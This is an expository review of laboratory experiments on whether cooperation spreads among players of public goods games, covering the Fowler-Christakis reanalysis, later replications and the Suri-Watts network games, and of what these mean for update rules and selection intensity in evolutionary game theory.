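# Contagion of cooperation in laboratory games and what it means for evolutionary models

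## The games, the meaning of contagion, and how evolutionary models change strategies

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fishing a shared stock and paying for a shared road are familiar cases. Experimenters recreate such situations in the laboratory with small sums of real money, and they have repeatedly found that many people give more after meeting people who gave, and less after meeting people who kept their money. Contagion of cooperation means this influence of one person's cooperation on another's. In the strong sense of the term, the influence spreads to people who never met the person who started it.

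Evolutionary game theory models populations in which some individuals cooperate and others do not. Theorists use these models to find out when cooperators can spread even though they earn less. Every such model contains an update rule, which determines whether a player keeps or changes strategy after seeing payoffs or behaviour. Laboratory games offer evidence on how people actually do this. How useful that evidence is to a modeller depends on what the experiments measure and what the models assume.

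### The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma

In a public goods game, the members of a group decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. A common version has four players with 20 units each, and every unit in the pot pays 0.4 units to each of the four. If g_i stands for the contribution of player i, that player earns

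π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).

Suppose the four players give 20, 10, 10 and 0 units. The pot holds 40 units, and each player receives 16 from it. The player who gave everything ends with 16, the two who gave half end with 26 each, and the one who gave nothing ends with 36. Together they have 104 units, compared with 80 if nobody had given. Each unit given returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so it costs the giver 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6. A player who cares only about money should therefore give nothing, whatever the others do, even though each player earns 32 if all give everything and only 20 if none gives.

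In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns a reward R. If both defect, each earns P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff" S. The ranking T > R > P > S defines the game. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, paid their participants T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = nothing. A player therefore earns 10 cents more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each earn 20 cents less than two cooperators. A two-person public goods game in which players give all or nothing has the same structure. Modellers mostly prefer the prisoner's dilemma because a yes-or-no choice is easier to follow through a population than an amount.

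### Conditional cooperation

People in these games give far more than nothing, and they give more when others give more. Economists call this conditional cooperation. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured it directly in the four-person game above. Each participant filled in a table stating how much he or she would give for each of the 21 possible average contributions of the others, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one person per group whose table would count, while the other three gave amounts they had chosen beforehand. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the participant money. The participants played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

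Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators. Thirteen entered zero on every line. Six followed the others up to about half the endowment, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four matched the others exactly, and the conditional cooperators mostly erred on the selfish side, with fewer than 12 per cent of their entries above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues reasoned that if people follow others but give a little less than they do each time, and some never give, contributions in a repeated game should drift downwards, as they usually do.

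The sample of 44 students at one university was small, but the pattern has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free riding was frequent, while people who gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did were very rare.

### Three meanings of contagion

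Conditional cooperation is already a kind of contagion, but researchers also use the word for effects that last longer or spread further. Suppose Anna gives generously in a group that includes Ben, and Ben gives more because of it. He is responding directly to someone he has met. If he still gives more several rounds later, among other people, the response has persisted. If Clara, who has never met Anna or seen what Anna did, gives more after playing with Ben, he has transmitted Anna's influence to her. Only this last case is contagion in the strong sense.

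The contribution table shows only that people respond directly to what others give. This evidence is convincing because the same person answers for every level of giving by the others, so differences between people cannot produce the result. But the table does not show whether Ben carries his response into a new group. Transmission requires that he respond and that his response last until he meets his next partner, and the effect should normally weaken along the way. If each person passes on a fifth of any change he or she sees, Clara's change will be a twenty-fifth of Anna's. The total effect across all players can still be sizeable, because the number of people within reach grows with each step.

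Outside the laboratory, influence is very hard to distinguish from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. He might also jump because they became friends through a shared taste for jumping, or through a shared love of roller-coasters that comes from the same thrill-seeking as the jumping, or because the bridge is collapsing under them both. Stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if influence is at work.

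Their formal argument is that Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even when neither affects the other. Joey's behaviour carries information about his hidden traits and, because friends resemble each other, about Ian's too. Ian's traits in turn affect what he does next. Controlling for Ian's own past does not remove the problem, and controlling for recorded traits does so only if they include everything that affects the friendship or everything that affects the behaviour. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), available network data are highly unlikely to be that rich, and friends also tend to share surroundings that can influence both of them in the same way.

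People who act altruistically tend to befriend others who do, which makes it hard to tell contagion of cooperation from similarity between friends. Random assignment solves this problem. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2009) analysed experiments that placed anonymous players in a new random group each round, with no two players meeting twice. Generous people were no more likely than anyone else to be grouped with other generous people, so if players who had met big givers went on to give more, similarity could not be the reason. The same holds for partners of partners. Even with random assignment, though, two players' contributions can move together merely because contributions often fall for everybody as a session goes on.

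### How strategies spread in a model

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in the 1970s. They dropped the assumption that players reason their way to a choice. Each individual simply has a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. For a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, theorists write this as the replicator equation: the share x of a strategy changes at the rate

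x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population).

In the prisoner's dilemma with the euro payoffs above, a defector earns on average 10 cents more than a cooperator, regardless of how many people in the population cooperate. The share of cooperators therefore shrinks towards zero unless everyone cooperates at the start. Theories of cooperation have to explain what could prevent this decline.

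Real populations are finite, and in a finite population luck matters. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the two update rules that recur most often in this literature. The Moran process comes from population genetics. At each step one individual is the parent, drawn at random but with chances proportional to fitness; its offspring has the same strategy and takes the place of a randomly chosen individual. Fitness depends on the payoff π from the game through

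fitness = 1 − w + w × π,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game has no effect on who reproduces. At w = 1 fitness is simply the payoff.

A population of five cooperators and five defectors illustrates the effect of w. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each individual's payoff is its average over the nine others. Cooperators then earn about 1.9 and defectors about 3.1. With w = 1, the next parent is a cooperator with a probability of 38 per cent. With w = 0.1, the probability is 47 per cent, so in any one step the number of cooperators is almost as likely to rise as to fall.

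The pairwise comparison rule suits imitation better. Two individuals meet at random and compare payoffs, and the first takes over the strategy of the second with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔπ)),

where Δπ is the second individual's payoff minus the first's and β, zero or larger, is again the intensity of selection. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical physics, where β corresponds to the inverse of temperature: a hot system jumps about at random, a cold one settles where the energy is lowest. It is still a standard choice, though the name of β varies. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) uses "choice intensity", and Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, treat β as a measure of how rational a learner is.

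The table gives the probabilities of switching when the other player has earned one unit more and one unit less. The last column gives the straight-line approximation ½ + βΔπ/4 for one unit more.

| β | Other earned 1 more | Other earned 1 less | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 300% (meaningless) |

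At β = 0.1 people copy a worse strategy nearly as readily as a better one. At β = 10 they practically never do.

Under either rule, a strategy that dies out never comes back, because there is nobody left to copy. Modellers therefore add exploration, which means that a player sometimes picks a strategy at random instead of copying someone. The probability of this is small and is called the exploration rate. The equivalent in a genetic model is mutation. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) argued that exploration rates should be much higher than mutation rates. Mutations in DNA are rare, but people in experiments try things out and attempt to outwit each other, so the researchers considered rates above 10 per cent reasonable for them. Such rates are far too high for the usual mathematics, which assumes that each new strategy dies out or takes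 over before the next one appears. This assumption requires the exploration rate times the square of the population size to be much smaller than 1. In a population of 100, a rate of 10 per cent makes the product 1,000.

### When selection counts as weak

Selection is weak when payoffs only slightly bias which strategy is adopted. Theorists like this case because they can replace the curve for p with a straight line and often solve the model with pen and paper. Many well-known results assume weak selection, including the rule that cooperation can spread on a fixed network if its benefit divided by its cost exceeds the number of neighbours.

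The approximation requires more than a small β, because small biases add up over the many steps it takes one strategy to replace another, and larger populations need more steps. When payoffs are averaged over opponents, population size times β must be much smaller than 1. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco derived a formula for the chance that cooperators take over, which holds at any intensity of selection. Suppose the payoffs are again 4, 3, 2 and 1, but each of 20 individuals adds up the payoffs from games with all 19 others. A defector then always has 21 units more than a cooperator. At β = 0.01, a cooperator who meets a defector switches with a probability of 55 per cent, which looks like weak selection. Yet by this formula, ten cooperators among ten defectors take over in only about 11 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent if payoffs had no effect. At β = 0.1, their chance is below one in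 a billion.

The example also shows that β can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the payoffs. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, note that under the pairwise comparison rule, multiplying all payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number, while adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing. A gap of 10 cents is 0.1 in euros and 10 in cents. With β = 1, the first gives a switching probability of 52.5 per cent and the second almost 100 per cent. This matters whenever a modeller borrows β from an experiment. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, for instance, sets β = 1 on the grounds that this is consistent with human behavioural experiments. That holds only to the extent that a unit of payoff in the model corresponds to the money at stake in the laboratory.

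If selection is weak, the exact update rule matters little. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) compared the probability that a single newcomer takes over a population under a broad class of imitation rules and under the Moran process. To a first approximation, this probability is the same for all of them once β is rescaled, except for rules under which small payoff differences have no first-order effect on copying or reproduction. This makes it easier to use laboratory findings in a model, since an experiment will rarely determine the whole curve.

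Results found under weak selection may not hold at higher intensities of selection. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, studied a public goods game that includes punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers were the most common type under weak selection, but defectors were the most common at moderate intensity. About a quarter of randomly generated two-player games with three strategies had at least one such change in the ranking. In two-player games with two strategies, the ranking does not change under imitation rules, provided the population has no network structure. In an infinite population, intensity only changes how fast the mix of strategies evolves.

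### From the laboratory to a population

The same equations have a genetic and a cultural reading. In the genetic reading, individuals inherit their strategies, a payoff changes the number of offspring, and an update is a birth and a death. In the cultural reading, people copy each other's behaviour, and an update takes as long as noticing what someone else is doing. Couto and colleagues remark that modellers usually study the two separately or treat them as interchangeable. Treating them as interchangeable is often harmless in the algebra but not when interpreting evidence, because weak selection means something different in each. In genetic terms, it may mean that the game is one of many things affecting how many offspring an individual leaves. That is often plausible, but not always. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* gives the example of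 peppered moths in industrial England, where soot made a single trait decisive. In cultural terms, weak selection means that payoffs have little influence on what people copy. Experimenters can estimate that influence, but they cannot learn from an afternoon of games played for a few euros how cooperation once affected the number of children people had.

Even in the cultural reading, an experiment records actions, whereas a model contains strategies. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues point out that most simple models equate the two, so any change in behaviour counts as a change of strategy. But a conditional cooperator who gives 15 units among givers and 3 among free riders has followed the same strategy throughout. In a model with only cooperators and defectors, she would appear to have imitated first one type and then the other.

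Fowler and Christakis suggest that contagion may play an important part in the evolution of cooperation, and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, takes contagion to imply that people change their behaviour under weak selection or none. With no selection (β = 0), people copy others regardless of payoffs, so a defector converts a cooperator exactly as often as the reverse, and the expected share of cooperators does not change. Contagion can reduce the advantage of defectors, but something else has to favour cooperation for it to become more common.

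In a laboratory session, people change their behaviour within an hour in response to a handful of strangers. An evolutionary model needs a rule for which behaviours become more common in a population over many such encounters, or over generations. The responses observed in the laboratory may be that update rule, or they may come from strategies that people already had before the session and that a slower cultural or genetic process has shaped.

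## How contributions spread among strangers who never meet twice

The best-known evidence that cooperation spreads to people who never met its source comes from experiments designed to test whether people would pay to punish free riders. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the results in 2002. Fowler and Christakis later realised that they could use the same data to test whether contributions spread from one group to the next.

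The 240 participants played six periods of the four-person public goods game, with 20 units each, and six periods with punishment added. After each period, everyone saw what the other three had given. In the periods with punishment, players could then spend up to 10 units to punish each of the others, and every unit spent took 3 units from the person punished. Contributions tended to fall over the six periods without punishment and rise over the six with it.

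### A network of past meetings

Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the anonymous groups after every period. This rules out similarity between partners as an explanation and removes the usual selfish reasons for returning generosity. If Anna makes a large contribution, Ben cannot repay her later, because he will never be in her group again. He also cannot build a reputation by giving more, because his next partners will not know how he behaved in the last group. If he still gives more after meeting Anna than after meeting a free rider, his experience in one group has affected how he behaves in the next.

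The reshuffling also creates a network whose links are past meetings rather than lasting ties. Suppose Anna and Ben share a group in period 1, and Ben and Clara share one in period 2. When Clara decides what to give in period 3, she has seen Ben's contribution but knows nothing of Anna's. Fowler and Christakis place Ben at one degree of separation from Clara and Anna at two. In period 3, Clara, like every participant, has three people at one degree and nine at two. Because no pair meets twice, these twelve people are all different, and only one such path connects her to each. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, object that distance in this sense differs from distance in a fixed network, where the same neighbours meet in every round.

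For each degree of separation, Fowler and Christakis estimated how much more a participant gave for every extra unit the other person had given. The other person's contribution came one period earlier at one degree, two periods earlier at two degrees, and so on. They controlled for the participant's own contribution in that earlier period and for the general rise or fall in contributions from period to period.

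| Degrees of separation | Observations per game | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,480 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.21) |
| 2 | 8,316 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) |
| 3 | 6,355 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) |
| 4 | 1,026 and 1,080 | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.14) | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. For four degrees, and for three degrees without punishment, they follow from the published standard errors.

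The effect at one degree is robust. It remains 0.17 in both games when the contributions of the other two group members are held constant. It is 0.17 and 0.14 in a model that compares each participant only with their own behavior in other periods, which rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation.

The same numbers describe the spread of free riding. If Anna gives one unit less, the model predicts that Ben will give 0.19 units less in the next period. Fowler and Christakis also checked whether people respond more strongly in one direction. In the game without punishment, participants changed their contributions by 0.26 units per unit in response to people who had given at least as much as they had, and by 0.15 units in response to people who had given less. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), and it almost vanishes in the game with punishment.

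### How one unit becomes three

Fowler and Christakis conclude that other participants triple each additional unit given in the first period. The figure comes from adding up the effects on everyone within reach. In the game without punishment, the three people who see Anna's extra unit in period 1 each give 0.19 more in period 2, 0.15 more in period 3, 0.08 more in period 4 and 0.17 more in period 5:

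3 × (0.19 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.17) ≈ 1.8.

Those three meet nine other people in period 2. Each of the nine gives 0.07 more in period 3 and again in period 5:

9 × (0.07 + 0.07) ≈ 1.2.

Together these make 3 units, with an interval from 2.4 to 3.6, on top of the unit that Anna herself gave. (The rounded figures shown here put the last product nearer 1.3.) With punishment, the direct part is 3 × (0.18 + 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.14 + 0.14), or about 2.1, and the indirect part is 9 × (0.05 + 0.04), or about 0.9. The total is again 3. The article prints the final 0.04 as 0.14, but the supplement by Fowler and Christakis has 0.04, and only this value fits their total.

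The sum includes only effects with p-values below 0.05. It therefore leaves out an estimate of 0.17 for the direct effect five periods later, which just misses the threshold, and small positive estimates for the nine people in other periods. With everything included, the total without punishment would be 3.9. The estimates also drop to 0.08 after three periods and rise to 0.17 after four, which a fading influence should not do, so the figure of three is rough.

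Even if the cascade occurs as described, it does not repay the person who starts it. Anna's extra unit costs her 0.6 units. She will never meet the three people who saw it again, so she gets nothing from their 1.8 units. She may later share a group with one of the other nine, but she would receive only 0.4 of any extra unit that person gives. Almost all the benefit goes to others, and defectors in the same session are as likely to receive it as cooperators. Fowler and Christakis instead look for an evolutionary advantage in the possibility that cascades make members of a group more alike and groups more different from one another.

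### Desired and actual contributions

Many participants gave exactly 0 or 20 units, which hides part of their response. Someone who gave 20 in one period may have wanted to give more in the next, but could not. Ordinary regression ignores these limits and tends to underestimate the relationship. Fowler and Christakis instead used interval regression, also called Tobit regression, which assumes that each participant has a desired contribution that can lie below 0 or above 20. It treats a recorded 0 as "0 or less" and a recorded 20 as "20 or more". The coefficients measure changes in the amount people would give if there were no limits.

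Participants' desired contributions can be quite different from what they actually give. Consider a participant who gave nothing in period 1 of the game without punishment. The predicted desired contribution in period 2 is −3.9 units after meeting someone who also gave nothing, and −3.9 + 20 × 0.19, or about −0.1, after meeting someone who gave all 20. The desired contribution is 3.8 units higher in the second case, but the most likely actual contribution is 0 in both. Some people in this position will give something, because individuals vary around the prediction, but the average contribution rises by much less than 3.8.

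In a Tobit model, the effect on the average actual contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the probability that the contribution lies strictly between the limits. If this probability is 60 per cent, 0.19 becomes 0.11. The supplement also has estimates based on a whole group's total contribution, which hardly correct for the limits. In these, each extra unit is associated with an increase of about 0.1 at one degree of separation. The tripling therefore applies to desired contributions, and the multiplier for units actually paid into the pot is probably closer to one and a half or two.

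### Whether a chain can reach the third degree

If Anna influences Clara only through Ben, the effect at two degrees should be the product of two direct effects. Without punishment, 0.19 × 0.19 is about 0.04, and with punishment, 0.18 × 0.18 is about 0.03. Both products lie within the estimated intervals, though the second barely does. At three degrees with punishment, the product is 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.006. The estimate is 0.06, ten times as large, and the lower end of its interval is 0.02. The estimate with punishment is also slightly higher at three degrees than at two, whereas an effect passed along a chain should weaken with every step.

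Several paths between the same two people could account for part of the gap. Each session had 24 participants. Looking back from period 4, each participant has three people at one degree and nine at two, which leaves only eleven others. The 27 possible three-step paths must therefore end within a small group, and the number of observations implies that each participant has about nine people at exactly three degrees. Even if every path ended with one of those nine, there would be an average of three paths per person, with a combined effect of just under 0.02.

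Slower paths with fewer steps have a larger effect. Suppose Ben meets Anna in period 1 and Clara in period 3, and Clara makes her choice in period 4. Ben's response to Anna after two periods is 0.15 per unit, and Clara's response to Ben is 0.18. The product is 0.027, more than four times the effect of a three-step chain. The delay can also be on Clara's side, if she meets Ben in period 2 and responds in period 4. Each participant in period 4 is at the end of 18 such paths and shares the session with 23 other people, so there is nearly one path per pair on average. Including these paths raises the expected effect to roughly 0.03 to 0.05, which is inside the interval. The influence would then be real contagion between people who had never met, but most of it would have passed through one intermediary rather than two.

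Differences between sessions could also produce an association between players' contributions, even without influence. Under punishment, contributions may climb quickly in one session and hardly at all in another. Anyone's contribution then helps to predict the session's overall trend, and therefore everyone else's later contributions. Fowler and Christakis adjusted for the average change from period to period, but at two and three degrees they did not adjust for differences between sessions. An association that arose this way would not fade with distance. The estimates for group totals with punishment are consistent with this, at about 0.1 for one, two and three degrees. Without punishment, they drop to 0.02 at three degrees.

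The supplement also tests directly whether the effect at two degrees runs through Ben, the person in the middle. With punishment, Ben's contribution accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.05 effect. When his contribution is held constant, a link of 0.03 remains between Anna's and Clara's contributions (p = 0.04). Shared drift would produce such a link, but so might something else Ben does, such as punishing Clara. Without punishment, Ben's contribution accounts for the whole 0.07 effect. However, that calculation uses an estimate of 0.28 for Anna's effect on Ben, which comes from a model that does not hold Ben's own earlier giving constant. With the main analysis's estimate of 0.19, the route through Ben would account for about 0.05 of the 0.07.

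The estimates at four degrees are close to zero, which is evidence against drift as the main cause, because drift should produce an association there too. But each participant has only about two people at that distance, and the interval for games with punishment reaches 0.06, so drift large enough to explain the association remains possible. The published intervals are also probably too narrow, because they allow for repeated observations of the same person but not for dependence within a session. If cooperation is contagious, everyone's contributions in a session will depend on everyone else's, and the 240 people made up only ten sessions of 24.

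Fowler and Christakis had earlier proposed a "three degrees of influence rule". In observational data on obesity, happiness and other matters, they found that people's behaviour correlates with that of others up to three degrees away but rarely farther. They present the laboratory results as experimental support for the rule. The evidence for the third degree is one estimate from one of the two games, and it is larger than a simple chain of influence would produce. The experiment also could not have shown where influence stops, because three degrees already include almost everyone in a session. The evidence for two degrees is much better because the effect appears in both games and is about as large as the direct effects imply.

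### Later tests with strangers

*Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) applied the same method to a larger data set that Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl had collected over the internet. The 846 participants were more representative of the general population than students are. They played six rounds in groups of three, again without meeting anyone twice. One version had no punishment, and the other four combined a low or high cost of punishing with a low or high impact on the person punished.

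The direct effect appeared in all five versions. It was 0.14 without punishment (0.05 to 0.22) and between 0.11 and 0.16 with it, somewhat less than in the older data. Beyond one degree, Bond found no effect in the version without punishment or in the two where punishment had little impact. With high-impact punishment, the effect at two degrees was 0.07 when punishing was expensive and 0.05 when it was cheap, though the second was only marginally significant. Finding no effect without punishment does not contradict Fowler and Christakis. If the effect passed from person to person, it would be 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02, at two degrees. That is probably too small to detect, since the intervals Bond gives for two degrees in other versions extend about 0.05 or 0.06 to either side.

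The largest indirect effect was again at three degrees, at 0.08 (0.03 to 0.14) in the version with cheap, high-impact punishment. A three-step chain would yield only 0.004, even with the highest direct effect in any version. Multiple paths also add less here, because groups of three allow only eight three-step paths back from each player, compared with 27 in groups of four. In the same version, the direct effect was 0.11 two rounds after a meeting, undetectable after three, 0.14 after four and 0.21 after five. It is hard to see why a single stranger's influence would grow with time. Drift shared by people who played together would explain both this growth and the large effect at three degrees.

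Bond's explanation is that cheap and effective punishment helps people establish a norm of giving, which then spreads. Punishment itself does not seem to spread, since neither analysis found that people who had been punished punished others more afterwards. Fowler and Christakis did find that, in the older data, each point of punishment Ben received raised Clara's contribution two periods later by 0.13 units, but Bond found no such effect in any of the four versions.

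An experiment can avoid the problem of shared drift by fixing what the first person gives and allowing only one path of influence. In *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015) did this with 125 students, who played chains of two-person public goods games in which each player had 10 tokens. The first player in every chain was a computer that gave either 9 tokens or 1, but the students believed that their partner was human. The student who played with the computer then played with a second student, who later played one more game with a new partner.

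Students who had met the generous computer player gave 1.9 tokens more in their next game than those who had met the selfish one. The two computer players' contributions differed by 8 tokens, so the direct effect was 0.24 per token. A Tobit regression on the same choices gave 0.39. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the regression's control for differences between individuals, and warn that such estimates exaggerate what an intervention would achieve. Part of the gap probably reflects the difference between desired and actual contributions. Among students at the second link, the effect was 0.04 per token in the raw averages and at most 0.13 in the regressions. None of these second-link figures was statistically different from zero.

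Students reduced their contributions from 4.5 to 2.8 tokens after meeting the selfish player and raised them from 4.3 to 4.7 after meeting the generous one, an increase that could be chance. This suggests that selfishness had more influence than generosity, but the experiment had no neutral first player for comparison, and contributions often fall from one game to the next anyway. The figures would be the same if contributions fell by 0.6 tokens regardless of the first player, and the selfish and generous players each shifted them by about one token in opposite directions.

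Liu and colleagues conclude that influence was direct but not indirect. Their estimates are nevertheless consistent with influence passing along a chain, which would predict an effect of 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06, at the second link. The raw estimate at that link is 0.04. With 31 students in each condition, the spread of contributions implies an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.22, which includes both zero and several times the predicted effect. The experiment would have needed at least ten times as many chains to distinguish an effect of 0.06 from zero.

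## Planted contributors in fixed networks

Neighbours and colleagues meet repeatedly, unlike the strangers in the experiments above. Suri and Watts tested whether cooperation spreads along such fixed ties. They ran 113 public goods games online with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Forty were preliminary games to check the method. In 24 of these, groups of four played for the same returns as in the data that Fowler and Christakis analysed. After the researchers adjusted for a smaller endowment, contributions followed nearly the same course as in the laboratory. A difference between online workers and students is therefore unlikely to explain why the two teams disagreed.

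The other 73 games each placed 24 players in a network for ten rounds. Every player had five neighbours and received 10 units per round. If c_i stands for the contribution of player i, that player earns

π_i = 10 − c_i + 0.4 × (c_i + the contributions of i's five neighbours).

Each unit given cost the giver the same as in the games with strangers, but it benefited five other people instead of three. After every round, players saw what each neighbour had given, but nothing about their neighbours' other neighbours.

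### Five network shapes

Suri and Watts compared five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was linked to everyone else in the group, to a random network, in which a player's neighbours were rarely neighbours of each other. Players always saw five neighbours, so they could not see the difference, but it could still affect them. Generous people might encourage each other in a closed group, while one person's influence could reach more people in a more open network.

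In 23 games with only human players, contributions fell in much the same way in all five networks. Suri and Watts tested for differences in each round, and the smallest p-value was 0.17. With only three to eight games per network, the tests could easily have missed small differences. A comparison of two networks with four games each would reliably detect only a gap of more than twice the standard deviation between games.

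We might also expect no difference between networks even if cooperation is contagious. Suppose everyone gives b units more for each extra unit any neighbour gives. Each person has five neighbours in all these networks, so a rise of one unit in the average contribution raises the next round's average by 5b, whatever the network's shape. The shape would matter only if people responded less evenly, for instance if they gave nothing until three neighbours were giving and then gave everything. The all-human games are evidence against strong effects of that kind, but they can't show whether influence travels beyond direct neighbours.

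Contributions tended to stay high in games where they started high, although first-round contributions cannot depend on the network. Suri and Watts use this to question an earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar, who found less cooperation in "small-world" networks, which combine close-knit neighbourhoods with a few long-range links. She added up choices over 80 rounds, but the gap in cooperation between networks was about as large at the start as at the end. Rounds of the same game are not independent observations, so the number of games matters far more than the number of choices.

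### One steadfast neighbour for everyone

In the next 30 games, a computer played four of the 24 positions. It gave all 10 units in every round of 13 games and nothing in every round of the other 17. Suri and Watts did not tell the players that some neighbours might be programs. They placed the four planted players so that each of the 20 human players had exactly one as a neighbour, except for four people in the random network.

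In all five networks, people gave more when the planted contributors gave everything and less when they gave nothing. Suri and Watts also calculated how much the 20 people's total contributions rose for each unit the planted contributors gave beyond what people gave in the all-human games. The rise was between 0.80 and 1.38 units. The last column shows the response per person, which is the total response divided by five because there were five people to every planted contributor. "Clustering" is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other.

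| Network | Clustering | All-human games | Games with planted full contributors | Response per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Two pairs of linked groups | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Ring of linked groups | 0.60 | 8 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 4 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.09 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |

The responses are close to the direct effect of 0.19 that Fowler and Christakis found among strangers, but they measure something different. A person's four human neighbours also had a planted contributor beside them, so part of the response may have come from those neighbours. If everyone's contribution rises by x for each extra unit from the planted players, then

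x = b + 4bx, which gives x = b / (1 − 4b).

With x = 0.2, the direct response b is only 0.11, and people's influence on each other accounts for the rest. If people respond only to the planted contributor, b is 0.2. The results of the games fit either case. The effect was no larger in closed groups than in the random network, and Suri and Watts infer from this that people next to a planted player hardly reinforced each other. But equal effects do not rule out reinforcement, because the formula gives the same x for any arrangement in which everyone has one planted and four human neighbours.

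### Two steadfast neighbours

Suri and Watts ran 20 more games to separate direct from indirect influence, with the four planted full contributors now placed in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two planted contributors as neighbours, while others had none but were linked to them through another person. This arrangement was impossible in the separate groups of six, so they used only the other four networks.

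People with two planted contributors as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one had given in the earlier games. Suri and Watts conclude that people hold back when nobody else gives, but are tempted to free ride when too many others give reliably. If they are right, conditional cooperation has a limit, though the contribution tables of Fischbacher and colleagues show such a limit in only a minority of people.

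The result is more surprising if people respond only to planted players than if they also influence each other. In the first case, two planted players should have about twice the effect of one, and something like free riding has to explain why they did not. In the second, the expected advantage of having two is much smaller. If b = 0.11 and a planted contributor gives 5 units more than a person would, one planted neighbour raises a person's contributions by about 1 unit when everyone else has one too. Two raise them by between 1.1 and 1.6 units, depending on how many of the person's other neighbours are also next to the pair. Chance could hide a difference at the lower end of this range, especially since the two arrangements were tried in different weeks. The result is a good reason to doubt that the effects of planted contributors add up, but weaker evidence that a second one does harm.

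People two steps from the planted contributors gave slightly less than people in the same positions in the all-human games. Suri and Watts drew all their players from a panel of 152, and many played repeatedly, some in as many as 40 games. If these players had become less generous over the months, that could have hidden a positive effect. To check, Suri and Watts ran more all-human games near the end and found that contributions were, if anything, slightly higher than before. People who had played many games also gave about as much as newcomers.

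### Why a cascade may not start

Conditional cooperation seems to imply that generosity will pass from Anna to Ben and on to Clara. Suri and Watts argue that this intuition comes from coordination games, in which players earn most by making the same choice. If Anna moves to a new messaging service, Ben has to move too to reach her, and Clara then has to follow Ben. Each person has a clear incentive to switch completely, so the change can spread far without weakening.

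A social dilemma gives Ben no such incentive, because he benefits from Anna's contribution whether or not he changes what he does. He may still follow her, out of fairness or to keep her giving, but a partial response is enough for either. In Boosey (2017), *Conditional cooperation in network public goods experiments*, players on a circle benefited only from their own and their immediate neighbours' contributions. Some were conditional cooperators, but others gave nothing or everything regardless of what others did. An earlier account of this work, Boosey (2013), reports that many people switched between these patterns. A chain of influence breaks easily if it has to pass through someone who ignores others or follows them only some of the time.

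Conditional cooperation can lower contributions as well as raise them. Ben may have one neighbour who gives everything, but his four other neighbours may discourage him even as he encourages them to give more. Suri and Watts found that two people's contributions were more alike if they were linked, and also if they shared a planted neighbour. This similarity did not raise the average contribution, because people became more alike in giving little as well as in giving a lot.

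### How large an indirect effect the games could detect

The test of indirect influence compares the 20 games with paired contributors to 19 all-human games on the same four networks. With these sample sizes, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. The standard deviation is calculated across games, using the average contribution in each game of the people two steps away.

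About 70 per cent of first-round contributions were either 0 or 10, so individuals differed a great deal. If their averages over ten rounds had a standard deviation of 3 units, and ten people in each game were two steps away, the average for those ten would vary by about 0.95 units from game to game by chance alone. The smallest effect the test could reliably detect would then be roughly 0.85 units, or more if whole games also differed from each other, as Suri and Watts report.

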